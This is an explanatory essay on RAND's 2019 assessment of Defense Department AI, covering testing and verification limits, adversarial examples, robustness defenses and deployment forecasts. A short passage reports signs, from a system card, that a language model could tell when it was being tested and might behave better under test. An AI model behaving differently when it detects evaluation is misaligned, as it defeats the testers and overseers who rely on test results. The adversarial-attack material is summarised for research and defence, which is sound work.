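# What RAND's 2019 report on Pentagon AI said about testing and safety

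## The report, its authors and its vocabulary

In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization with close ties to the US military, published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment of how ready the US Department of Defense was to use artificial intelligence (AI). Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) found that the department fell short in every area they examined, including its organization, data and staff. They also found that neither the department nor the companies and universities it might turn to for help could yet check and test AI well enough to be sure it would perform safely.

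Militaries normally rely on tests when they buy equipment. Engineers list what a radar or a missile must do, and testers check whether it does those things. Much of the AI that interested the Pentagon in 2019 used machine learning. These programs learn patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so testers have much less to inspect.

### Who asked for the study

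The study grew out of section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, part of the yearly law that sets US defense policy. In that section, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to put one senior official in charge of coordinating the department's AI work. Under section 238(e), that official had a year to report on AI advances relevant to the armed forces and on the department's "competitiveness" in the field, and to make recommendations. The department already had a central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), founded in June 2018. In December 2018 the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, asked a Pentagon-sponsored research center at RAND to carry out an independent assessment. Shanahan did not formally become the coordinating official until October 2019, which may be why the authors describe their work only as "in the spirit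 of" section 238(e).

In January 2019 RAND staff met the congressional aides who had drafted the clause, and the aides narrowed it considerably. They already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and their possible military uses and did not want another, though they thought some "myth busting" might help. By "competitiveness" they meant whether the department was in a fit state to build and buy AI, not how it compared with rival powers. So the study has no evidence on whether the Chinese or Russian militaries tested AI better than the American military did. All the companies and universities the team interviewed were also American.

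When the study came out on December 17, reporters read it mainly as a judgment on management. Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* concluded that it did not. FedScoop opened with the JAIC's need for more resources and described RAND as an independent auditor. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) put testing last in its opening list of shortfalls. It was also more suspicious about RAND's independence, noting that the JAIC had commissioned a report that "unsurprisingly" recommended more power for the JAIC. That suspicion is fair where the report discusses budgets and authority, but less so for the finding on testing, which was hardly welcome news for an office meant to spread AI through the department quickly, although the authors did want the JAIC to coordinate the fix.

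### The question and the evidence

Tarraf and colleagues asked how well placed the department was to build or acquire, test, transition and sustain AI at scale. To "transition" a technology is to move it from the laboratory into service, and "at scale" meant deployment across the department, beyond prototypes and isolated uses. They declined to define AI. Their interviewees could not agree on a definition, and the official definitions they collected also differed.

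They broke the question into six dimensions:

- **organization**: strategy, resources, and who has authority over what
- **advancement**: research, prototyping, and the means of checking and testing the technology
- **adoption**: buying AI, fielding it, maintaining it and adapting military practice to it
- **innovation**: the department's internal culture and its ways of bringing in outside ideas
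- **data**: the data themselves, the rules for using them, and the computing infrastructure
- **talent**: recruiting, keeping and developing skilled people

The authors group testing with research under advancement, not with procurement under adoption. This fits their view of AI testing as a science that still needed work. A procurement office might instead see it as a check on a finished product before it reaches the troops.

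The evidence came from four parallel efforts. The team held 59 interviews in the Defense Department and nine elsewhere in the federal government, and a second set of 25 in industry and nine in universities. The industry interviews included Amazon and Lockheed Martin, as well as investment banks and hospitals, which the team thought resembled the Pentagon in useful ways. Other researchers wrote six historical case studies, covering the department's earlier work on AI, its software development, its preparation for cyber conflict, its Cold War "offset strategy", its adoption of drones, and Big Safari, an Air Force program that modifies aircraft quickly. A fourth group reviewed the department's spending on AI, but RAND did not publish that part.

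Interviews lasted about an hour. The team took notes but made no recordings, and promised not to quote anyone or attribute a remark to a person or an organization. They sorted several hundred pages of notes by topic, with one heading for the state of AI testing. Under that heading, they separated notes on the department's needs and capabilities from notes on how outside organizations made sure their AI worked. Readers can see which institutions took part but cannot trace any opinion about testing to its source.

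The authors acknowledge other limits. They had about nine months, did not interview the national laboratories or the intelligence agencies, and found companies hard to reach. The report also gives two dates for the first government interview, February 27 in an appendix and April 3 in the main text. The authors do not discuss a gap that matters more here. Only one federal office on their list, in the Navy, has "Test & Evaluation" in its name, and the Pentagon's own Office of Operational Test and Evaluation does not appear. That is an odd omission for a report with a finding about testing, though some of the people they met elsewhere may well have known the subject.

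The team filled the gap with its own judgment. Its members had backgrounds in control theory, machine learning and software engineering, among other fields, and they also drew on published research. They overruled common opinions among interviewees that they thought were wrong, and they give a belief about AI testing as their example. The finding is therefore best read as an expert assessment informed by interviews, not as a poll of practitioners.

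The authors left out ethical principles on the JAIC's instructions, because the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, was already drafting a set for the department. "Safety" in their finding therefore means only that a system performs dependably and does no unintended harm. This includes whether a machine that looks for missile launchers will mistake a school bus for one, but not whether a machine should ever select a human target.

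### Justin Grana's part

The cover lists 24 names, with Danielle Tarraf first and Justin Grana sixth. The fourth through eleventh names are in alphabetical order, so Grana's position doesn't show how much Grana contributed. The authors write as "we" throughout and don't attribute any chapter or passage to an individual. They mention that they split into four subteams but not who belonged to which. The findings, including the line on testing, are therefore the team's and can't be quoted as Grana's personal view.

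RAND's speaker biographies from November 2019, posted by NSI (2019), describe Grana as "an associate economist at the RAND Corporation". In a curriculum vitae from that July, Grana (2019) dates the job to 2018 and also lists a post teaching game theory at RAND's graduate school. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Grana's doctoral dissertation, which American University accepted in 2016, applied it to detecting cyberattacks. Tarraf and colleagues list game theory among their team's skills, and Grana probably supplied it, though they do not say so.

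*Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing* (2020) is a better source for Grana's own ideas about machine learning. It is about attackers who use a machine-learning service's answers to work out the hidden parameters of the model behind it. Most earlier defenses altered the answers, but Grana's alters the queries before they reach the model, to hide the parameters while barely changing the output. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) uses game theory to compare a military force of many small units with one that fights in larger blocks. Neither paper deals directly with how to test an AI system before relying on it.

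### Verification, validation, testing and evaluation

Tarraf and colleagues group verification, validation, testing and evaluation under the abbreviation VVT&E. Later writers often change the order. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, uses "TEVV" for the same four activities.

The RAND authors group the terms in pairs by who gains trust from each. Verification and validation let a system's designers trust their own design. Testing and evaluation let managers judge whether the system meets its requirements, and let the people who will use and operate it trust it too. A program needs both pairs because a designer's confidence, even if well founded, does not by itself lead a soldier who has never met the designer to trust the system.

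Engineers conventionally distinguish verification from validation, though pairing the terms obscures the difference. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. A system can pass one and fail the other, as illustrated by an example that Tarraf and colleagues use for a slightly different purpose.

Take a program that searches satellite images for missile launchers. Two measures describe how well it does:

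- **Precision** is the share of the flagged objects that really are launchers.
- **Recall** is the share of all the launchers in the images that the program flags.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specification requires at least 95 percent precision and does not mention recall. Testers run the program on images that contain 100 launchers. It flags 40 objects, 38 of which are launchers. Precision is 38/40, or 95 percent, so the program meets its specification and verification succeeds. But recall is only 38/100, or 38 percent. An analyst who relies on the program would miss 62 launchers, so validation fails.

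The fault in this program is a wrong requirement, not a bug, and it is an easy mistake to make. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told a House committee in December 2018 that commercial search applications favor precision over recall. That suits a shopper, who wants the first few results to be good and won't notice what was left out. The RAND authors point out that for an analyst looking for launchers, finding as many as possible matters more than being right about each one.

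The department's own rules for buying equipment divide testing differently, into two formal levels. Developmental testing helps engineers during design and checks that the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether the system is effective and suitable in use. With the launcher program, a developmental test might confirm the 95 percent figure on a set of reference images. An operational test might have working analysts use the program and count how many launchers they find, which would reveal the low recall. Tarraf and colleagues deliberately look beyond both levels to earlier stages of research, when there is no finished product to test, so their finding covers a model in a laboratory as well as a system about to enter service.

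They also warn that the exact meaning of verification and validation varies by field. Machine learning's usage is especially confusing. In that field, a "validation set" is a batch of examples that developers hold back while training a model so that they can tune it. A good score on that batch is useful, but it does not establish that the model meets anyone's need.

### Three classes of military AI

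How much testing a system needs, and how hard that testing is, depends on where the system will work. A program that recognizes cats in web pictures and one that recognizes missile launchers on a battlefield in real time may look like the same technology to a user. Tarraf and colleagues judged that the cat program was feasible in 2019 and that the battlefield program might not be. They explain the difference with four factors, which they also use to define a spectrum from "enterprise AI" to "operational AI."

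| Factor | Enterprise AI | Operational AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the environment | Tight | Partly out of the military's hands, with an adversary at work |
| Data, computing power and communications | Ample | Often scarce |
| Tempo | Relaxed, sometimes hours or days | Fast, up to real time |
| Consequences of failure | Limited, with recovery possible | Grave |

The authors give software that manages service members' health records as an example of enterprise AI. It runs in an office, usually in the United States, on good computers and with time to correct mistakes. They put the Patriot air defense system, which has to deal with incoming missiles and aircraft during combat, at the opposite end of the range. Patriot entered service in the 1980s, long before the recent boom in machine learning, so including it also shows how broadly they understood AI.

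"Mission-support AI" falls between the two and helps analysts and planners. The standard example is Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to help people sort through huge amounts of drone video with machine learning. The drones film in the theater of war, where the military can't control the weather or the enemy, but the processing takes place in the United States, where computing power is easier to supply. A human analyst also reviews the program's output before anyone makes a decision based on it.

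The authors call these classes simplified constructs and draw them as overlapping circles with fuzzy edges. The four factors are independent in principle, but the classes work because the factors tend to vary together in practice. A battlefield, for example, is usually hostile, short of bandwidth, fast-moving and unforgiving of mistakes all at once.

The four factors sometimes don't go together, and then the class label can mislead. RAND's own summary of the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), gives health records at military hospitals as a case where the consequences of failure "might be negligible". Often they would be, but a program that dropped a penicillin allergy from a patient's file could kill that patient, even in a calm setting with excellent computers. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure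 can kill, injure or cause other grave damage, which depends only on the last factor, the consequences of failure. Tarraf and colleagues expected most safety-critical systems to be in mission-support and operational AI and thought the problem of testing was most acute there, but they found that problem in all three classes.

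## Why existing methods could not show that machine learning is safe

Tarraf and colleagues judged that AI testing in 2019 was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications," especially in safety-critical systems. Testers could not show that such a system was safe, even if it was. The authors did not argue that military AI as a whole was dangerous, and they expected some back-office AI to be ready for wide use within five years. They also did not blame the Pentagon's testers, because the gap was "not a uniquely DoD [Department of Defense] problem." FedScoop quoted Tarraf as saying more bluntly that many AI applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems."

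### What the interviews support

The technical people the team met in government agreed that the field had no reliable way to check and test AI, and nothing close to a guarantee when lives were at stake. The problem came up in 16 of the 68 federal interviews, and interviewees called it a major reason combat AI was not nearly ready. Five of the seven technical academics also raised concerns about testing machine learning. The subject came up in only some industry interviews, but those who discussed it agreed that it was hard and important.

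The 16 out of 68 interviews can't be turned into a meaningful percentage, because many of the 68 were about personnel, data or budgets, where AI testing had no reason to come up, and the report doesn't give the number of technical people asked. The team also chose interviewees for their roles and partly by availability, so the sample wasn't random. The absence of the Office of Operational Test and Evaluation from the interviews is a real weakness, though the acknowledgments thank J. Michael Gilmore, who ran that office until 2017, for "helpful perspectives."

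One federal interviewee guessed that the big AI companies had better methods that they kept to themselves. The company interviews did not support that guess, although a company might not reveal valuable methods to a visiting researcher. The interviews are good evidence that well-placed people knew of no solution but weaker evidence that none existed, so the finding depends mostly on the technical argument.

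### Formal analysis

Engineers usually check safety-critical control systems, such as autopilots, with formal mathematical analysis or large numbers of simulations. In formal analysis, they prove that a system cannot break a stated rule for any input in a given range, not just for the inputs that testers try. Tarraf and colleagues called formal analysis elegant but said that it typically does not scale to large systems.

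Neural networks, the programs behind most recent machine learning, are hard to verify. A network turns an input into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. To prove something about it, a verification tool starts with a range of inputs, such as every version of a photograph in which each pixel is slightly brighter or darker, and calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. If the lowest possible final score for "school bus" is above the highest possible final score for "missile launcher," the network will not label any photograph in the range a missile launcher. But the calculated ranges are usually too wide, and the scores often overlap even when the network is reliable. The tool then splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again on each. The number of pieces can double with every split, so the work can quickly become unmanageable.

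Researchers have made progress since 2019. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that is the best public record of this progress. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Size alone is therefore no longer an absolute barrier, although some of the problems about that network let only a single pixel change. But one part of the contest uses two image classifiers built on the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. These classifiers had only about 70,000 parameters each, while large language models can have billions. The team that supplied the classifiers had cut them down because transformers are hard to verify, and the classifiers labeled only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

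Kaulen also measured how often a leading tool fails to reach an answer. The test used image classifiers that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and it ran out of time on 5 percent of them overall and 14 percent for the hardest network. That network labeled 85 percent of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60 percent of the images that tiny changes in brightness would not change the label.

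The proofs also cover only very small disturbances. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter. Proving that the robot still recognizes a chair after such a movement is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the robot would recognize the chair in fog or smoke, or if the chair were lying on its side.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) called neural network verification "an open problem" in last year's contest report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 report repeats the sentence word for word, so the phrase proves little, but the contest problems support it. The field is busier, with thirteen tools in the 2026 ranking against seven the year before. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. AI may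 well speed up this work further, but for now RAND's premise about scale holds for the systems that matter most.

Even with faster tools, a proof would still apply only to a mathematical description of a system, which may leave out something important. One contest problem for these tools is to prove that a neural network can keep a small drone stable. The drone in the problem is itself a simplified neural network, trained to imitate a drone that moves in two dimensions. If the imitation is poor, the real drone can crash even if the proof is correct. Tarraf and colleagues raised this objection to both formal analysis and simulation, which they said may miss critical parts of the real world.

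RAND's 2019 report called the verification of machine learning "largely uncharted territory" but noted growing interest in it. Its example was Assured Autonomy, a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. The program looked for ways to keep checking systems that contain machine learning, both during design and in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) now recommends formal methods to government test teams as a complement to physical testing.

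### Simulation

Simulation works much better for large systems. Testers can put a complete aircraft program through a million virtual flights without having to prove anything about its inner workings. But to draw a conclusion about real flights, they need to know how closely the virtual world matches the real one, and whether the simulated situations occur about as often as they would in service. Tarraf and colleagues objected that it is hard to ground simulation in a theory that would justify confidence in the result.

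DARPA later ran into this problem with a program that flies a fighter jet in close combat. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. But when it flew a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard, it no longer performed as it had in the simulator, according to Josh Wallin, a defense researcher cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. One case doesn't discredit simulation, but the simulated victories gave no adequate warning of the difference, which the test team found in flight before anyone relied on the program.

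In a report on AI testing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Wallin recommended that the Pentagon provide "common, validated modeling and simulation tools" (CNAS, 2025). So more than five years after the RAND study, the department still needed simulators that testers had checked against reality.

### Training data and software

With machine learning, testers have to check the training data as well as the program. Suppose every training photograph of a missile launcher shows it on sand. The model may learn to identify launchers by the sand, and a test set from the same source won't reveal the mistake. Unlike a radar, a set of photographs has no obvious specification to check it against. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that the training data needed "verification" too, but admitted that they were using the word loosely because it was not yet clear what this would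 involve.

The authors rejected the view, held by many interviewees, that AI testing was ordinary software testing. They pointed out that software testing was only a small component of AI testing and was itself still an unsolved problem, especially for long programs that people had patched many times. When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, an engineer can usually trace the error to particular instructions and rewrite them. In a large neural network, the error may come from millions of numbers, none of which means much on its own.

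The Department of Defense now largely agrees, at least about machine learning. Its 2025 guidebook covers tests of data sets, of the models that developers train on them, and of the complete systems. But it also warns that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and lists five reasons:

- Outputs are unpredictable in practice.
- Small changes in the input can change the result.
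- Some models are complex and opaque.
- Models have a huge number of parameters.
- Outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways.

This is an admission from the department's own testing officials, so it deserves more weight than another outside critique.

The guidebook also gives a reason to narrow RAND's claim. The department sees no special testing problem in AI that only follows rules written by people, and calls it "just software." Yet RAND's report lists the Patriot air defense system among its examples of operational AI. Insofar as Patriot follows human-written rules, testers can use the standard methods, with all their usual difficulties, and RAND's argument about training data and retraining doesn't apply. The finding is therefore sound for machine learning but too broad for "AI applications" in general.

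### Retraining and the number of tests

The Pentagon traditionally takes equipment through research, purchase, fielding and maintenance, in that order. Testers examine a nearly finished product before it reaches the troops, and their results stay useful because the product changes slowly. The RAND team planned its study around this sequence, but then found that the sequence did not suit AI and combined its findings on research with those on purchase and use.

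AI developers work in a spiral. They design and train a model, deploy it, collect new data and user feedback, and train it again. Some retraining is meant to improve the model, and some only keeps its performance from slipping as conditions change. For instance, if an enemy repainted its vehicles, a model that had learned the old colors would begin to miss them. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that a fielded system might need retraining every few days or even every few hours. Two federal interviewees concluded that a system also needs a new round of testing after each retraining.

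Suppose, for illustration, that the military wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. That is a reasonable requirement, since a system that handles 1,000 cases a day would still fail about once every ten days at that rate.

If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers need enough trials that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

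(1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

The testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which takes a month at 1,000 trials a day. If the developers retrain the model every week, each version gets only 7,000 trials. Even with no failures, 7,000 trials can only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300.

The real task is harder. The trials must be independent, so 30,000 frames of video from one flight don't count as 30,000 trials. They must also resemble the system's actual use. The National Academies explain that operational testing puts representative users in conditions as close as possible to combat. Arranging that 1,000 times a day would be an extraordinary effort. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and even a system ten times safer than required would have roughly a one in four chance of failing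 at least once in the first 30,000.

Last week's test results should probably still count as some evidence about this week's model, since the two models are probably much alike. But testers would need to know how far retraining can change the failure rate, and a small average change can hide a large one in rare situations. They could run all 30,000 trials in a simulator in an afternoon, but they would still need to know how well the simulator matches the world. Freezing the model for a month would allow the full test, but the model would be a month out of date by the time it was fielded.

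The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalize from any particular test. It advises involving testers from the start of development and evaluating continuously. This should catch problems sooner and make each round of testing cheaper, but it doesn't establish how much of the evidence from testing one version of a model applies to the next.

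### Monitoring a system in use

Several industry interviewees suggested a practical alternative, which was to watch the system while it works and step in when something goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues replied that this makes sense only if people can detect the failure early enough, manage its consequences, and take the system offline. These conditions are easier to meet for a payroll program than for a missile defense system that uses machine learning.

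| Condition | Payroll program | Missile defense system |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Accountants can compare payments with records before or soon after payday | Operators may have only seconds to notice a misidentified aircraft |
| Manageable consequences | The office can correct a wrong payment | A missed missile or a hit on a friendly aircraft can kill people |
| Option to switch off | Clerks can take over for a few days | Switching off during an attack may leave the target undefended |

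For payroll, monitoring could reasonably replace much of the testing that nobody knows how to do. It still takes some care, because accountants will quickly notice a salary of a million dollars but might miss small errors across thousands of payments for months. For missile defense, however, all three conditions can fail at the same time.

Engineers can sometimes arrange for a pilot or a backup system to take over when an AI makes a mistake. When DARPA put its dogfighting program into a real jet, the test pilot on board could disable the AI, take control and land. That was a good way to run an experiment, but a pilot under enemy fire would have much less time to notice a mistake and recover. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook includes a design for "runtime assurance," in which a monitor watches an AI component and hands control to a safer backup when necessary. This helps if a good backup exists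 and the monitor detects the problem in time, so testers have to check the monitor too.

The military may sometimes have good reason to use a system that fails these conditions. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the consequences of failure might sometimes be less serious than having no capability at all. A commander facing incoming missiles, for example, might reasonably prefer an unproven defense to none. But the commander would be accepting a risk that monitoring had not shown to be small.

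### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in similar conditions outside it. That was a fair assumption for the image classifiers of 2019, and RAND's report did not discuss it. It is less safe for recent language models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), records more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even 30,000 flawless trials may show only how it behaves in tests. The Department of Defense left the specific problems of testing generative AI, which includes these models, to later editions of its guidebook.

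## Robustness and safety as unsolved research problems

Better test methods would not have removed every problem that Tarraf and colleagues saw. They also criticized deep learning itself, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and that produced most of the recent advances. They had three complaints, and each gives testers a different reason to distrust a good result:

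- **Deep learning is fragile.** A small change in the input can make a model fail, so a high score on ordinary images can hide serious weaknesses.
- **Developers optimize it for commercial uses.** A model can score well on a measure that matters little to the military.
- **It is "artisanal."** Developers handcraft a model for one application and it often works badly on another, so test results don't carry over either.

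Fragility is a lack of robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs differ from the training data, whether by chance or because an adversary changed them. A model can be accurate on average without being robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defenses, calls robustness "orthogonal to performance" because an adversary can often reduce even a model that outperforms people to random guessing. A robust model may still be dangerous if its developers trained it to do the wrong thing.

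### Adversarial examples

Tarraf and colleagues based the claim that AI is fragile on "adversarial examples," inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They cited *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term.

To a neural network, an image is a long list of pixel values *x*, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The network *f* turns the list into a label, *f*(*x*). The researchers started with an image that the network labeled correctly, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

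*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every value of *x* + *r* still between 0 and 1

Finding the very smallest change is usually too hard, so they had a computer minimize a sum instead:

*c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The loss falls as the network becomes more likely to give the wrong label. The other term penalizes large changes, and *c* sets the balance between the two. The attacker's computer adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce the sum. This is much like training, except that in training a developer adjusts the network to suit the images.

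The method worked on every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. One well-known classifier labeled a series of pictures "ostrich" after almost invisible changes. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of simple networks to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every ordinary image. If so, random tests would rarely find one, even though an adversary searching for one could find it nearly anywhere. The 30,000 flawless trials that would establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 assume that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, which is not true in war.

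Keeping a military network secret only partly protects it. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit images, then altered images to fool one of them. At their original size, the changes rarely fooled the other network, which mislabeled 5.9 percent of the images, compared with 2.4 percent with random noise. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, it mislabeled 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent with noise.

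An enemy doesn't need access to the image file either, because altering the physical object can be enough. DARPA (2019) described a visibly altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said a sticker might hide a tank from a model or make the model mistake it for a school bus.

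All eight federal interviewees whom the RAND team asked about such attacks considered them a serious problem with no clear technical solution. Some expected a "cat-and-mouse game" of small advances in attack and defense for as long as machine learning remained the dominant kind of AI. One worried less about precise deception than about attacks that confuse a system generally, so that neither its operator nor the attacker can predict what it will do. That worry seems reasonable, because causing any wrong answer takes less control than making a system mistake a tank for a school bus. Testers can also check for a particular deception, but they have no list of everything a confused system might do.

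### Commercial aims and missed launchers

RAND's example of a commercial aim was favoring precision over recall in search software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models search the same satellite images, which contain 100 missile launchers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 50 | 300 |
| Launchers among them | 48 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2 | 205 |
| Launchers missed | 52 | 5 |
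| Precision | 96% | 32% |
| Recall | 48% | 95% |

Model A looks better to a commercial developer, but it would still miss 52 launchers even if it were immune to every sticker. RAND's preference for recall makes sense when analysts check the flags, because they can dismiss a false alarm by looking at it but have no particular reason to look at a launcher the model never flagged. At 30 seconds per flag, checking all 300 of model B's flags takes two and a half hours.

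Model B finds 47 more launchers than model A but raises 203 more false alarms, about 4.3 for each extra launcher. It is therefore the better choice if missing a launcher is more than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which is clearly true when a false alarm takes half a minute of an analyst's time.

Model A becomes the better choice when false alarms matter more. If a weapon fired at every flagged object without a human check, it would attack 205 things that were not launchers with model B and two with model A. Model A could also be the better choice if there were too few analysts. If they had time to check only 50 flags, they would find 48 launchers with model A and about 16 with a random selection of model B's flags.

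This is probably the easiest of RAND's three complaints to fix, since developers can often raise recall just by lowering the score at which a model flags an object. Other commercial habits are harder to change. Companies assume they can reach the cloud whenever a model needs retraining, but a unit in combat may have no connection. Large sets of battlefield images may not exist, and RAND did not know whether artificial images could replace them.

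### Models built for one job

The complaint that models were "artisanal", needing a new design for each task, is now the most outdated, because today's large language models do many kinds of work without being redesigned. Tarraf and colleagues had noted that transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another, might eventually help.

A general-purpose model is harder to test than one built for a single task. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare language models with older image classifiers in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. For a classifier, testers know the correct label and can limit how far an attacker may change each pixel. With a language model, an attacker can write anything, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the model's answer was harmful. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second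 team may not be able to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues say that resistance to tiny pixel changes, an older problem they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved even though the field has moved on.

### Defenses since 2019

The most widely studied defense is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, and it slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. On harder images, adversarial training has usually reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

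*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy on ordinary pictures was lost in 186 defended image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model labeled 93.6 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.28 percent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the full range. The best undefended model labeled 99.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, so a buyer who chose the robust model would get about 13 times as many errors on ordinary pictures and still get wrong answers on about a quarter of attacked ones.

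The results were worse on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. The 30 defended models averaged 73.1 percent on ordinary photographs and 46.7 percent under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Their ordinary accuracy was 17.9 points below that of the best undefended model, but part of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel found a gap of 8.5 points against undefended models of matching design, which is a fairer measure of how much the defense reduces accuracy.

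Object detectors, which locate objects in a scene, are closer to what the military needs. Researchers score them by average precision, which combines precision and recall across many flagging thresholds. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defenses against "patches," patterns that hide a person from a detector. Under attack, the detectors averaged 30.7 out of 100 without a defense and 76.5 with the best one.

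That is a large improvement, but it shrank when the attackers knew which defense they faced. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks tailored to specific defenses could get around many of them. One defense held up fairly well, but it took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for air defense, and in physical tests it tended to mistake people for patches.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the detector itself to resist attack instead of adding a separate filter. They tested it against two kinds of clothing with deceptive patterns, using attacks that took the defense into account. It scored 60.2 on one and 56.4 on the other, and the higher score was 29.7 points above the best earlier defense. This is progress, but still well short of what a safety-critical system would need. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) has since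 reported new patches that sharply reduced the performance of seven mainstream detectors.

The prediction of RAND's interviewees has held up well so far. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) uses their phrase "game of cat-and-mouse" to describe a contest in which an attacker needs to find only one undefended opening.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

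In February 2019, ten months before RAND's report came out, DARPA announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defenses tended to work only against particular attacks, and the program sought defenses against broad categories of attacks, along with a theory of why models are vulnerable.

By March 2024, GARD had passed some of its defenses and tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and no money for 2025 because the work was ending. The researchers also released free software for testing defenses and a collection of photographs of physical patches. Turek called the defenses "state-of-the-art," and they may well have been, but the tailored attacks that Zheng and colleagues ran a year later suggest that the broad protection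 GARD was meant to provide is still missing. The test tools are probably the program's more lasting contribution.

Laboratory results may also exaggerate the danger. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone from no more than nine meters away, and even within that range the attacks grew weaker with distance. A drone would usually be much farther away. Experiments with ordinary cameras don't show how well such attacks would work on radar or infrared sensors.

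DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The agency's next program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a team of mock attackers to try such attacks on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic conditions. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's *SABER* says the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown."

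### The deployment forecast

Tarraf and colleagues also gave a rule-of-thumb estimate of when the recent advances in AI would be ready for use at scale, assuming adequate investment from 2019 onward.

| Class of AI | Time from 2019 | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Up to five years | By 2024 |
| Most mission-support | Five to ten years | 2024 to 2029 |
| Most operational | More than ten years | After 2029 |

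RAND's 2019 report allowed that individual systems could arrive sooner than it forecast, especially in digital fields such as electronic warfare (the contest over radio and radar signals) or where a flawed system was better than none. In their 2021 summary, Tarraf and colleagues added that the department should pursue faster progress in some cases, even in operational AI. These exceptions are sensible, but they make the forecast hard to disprove, since a single autonomous drone in service before 2029 would not contradict it.

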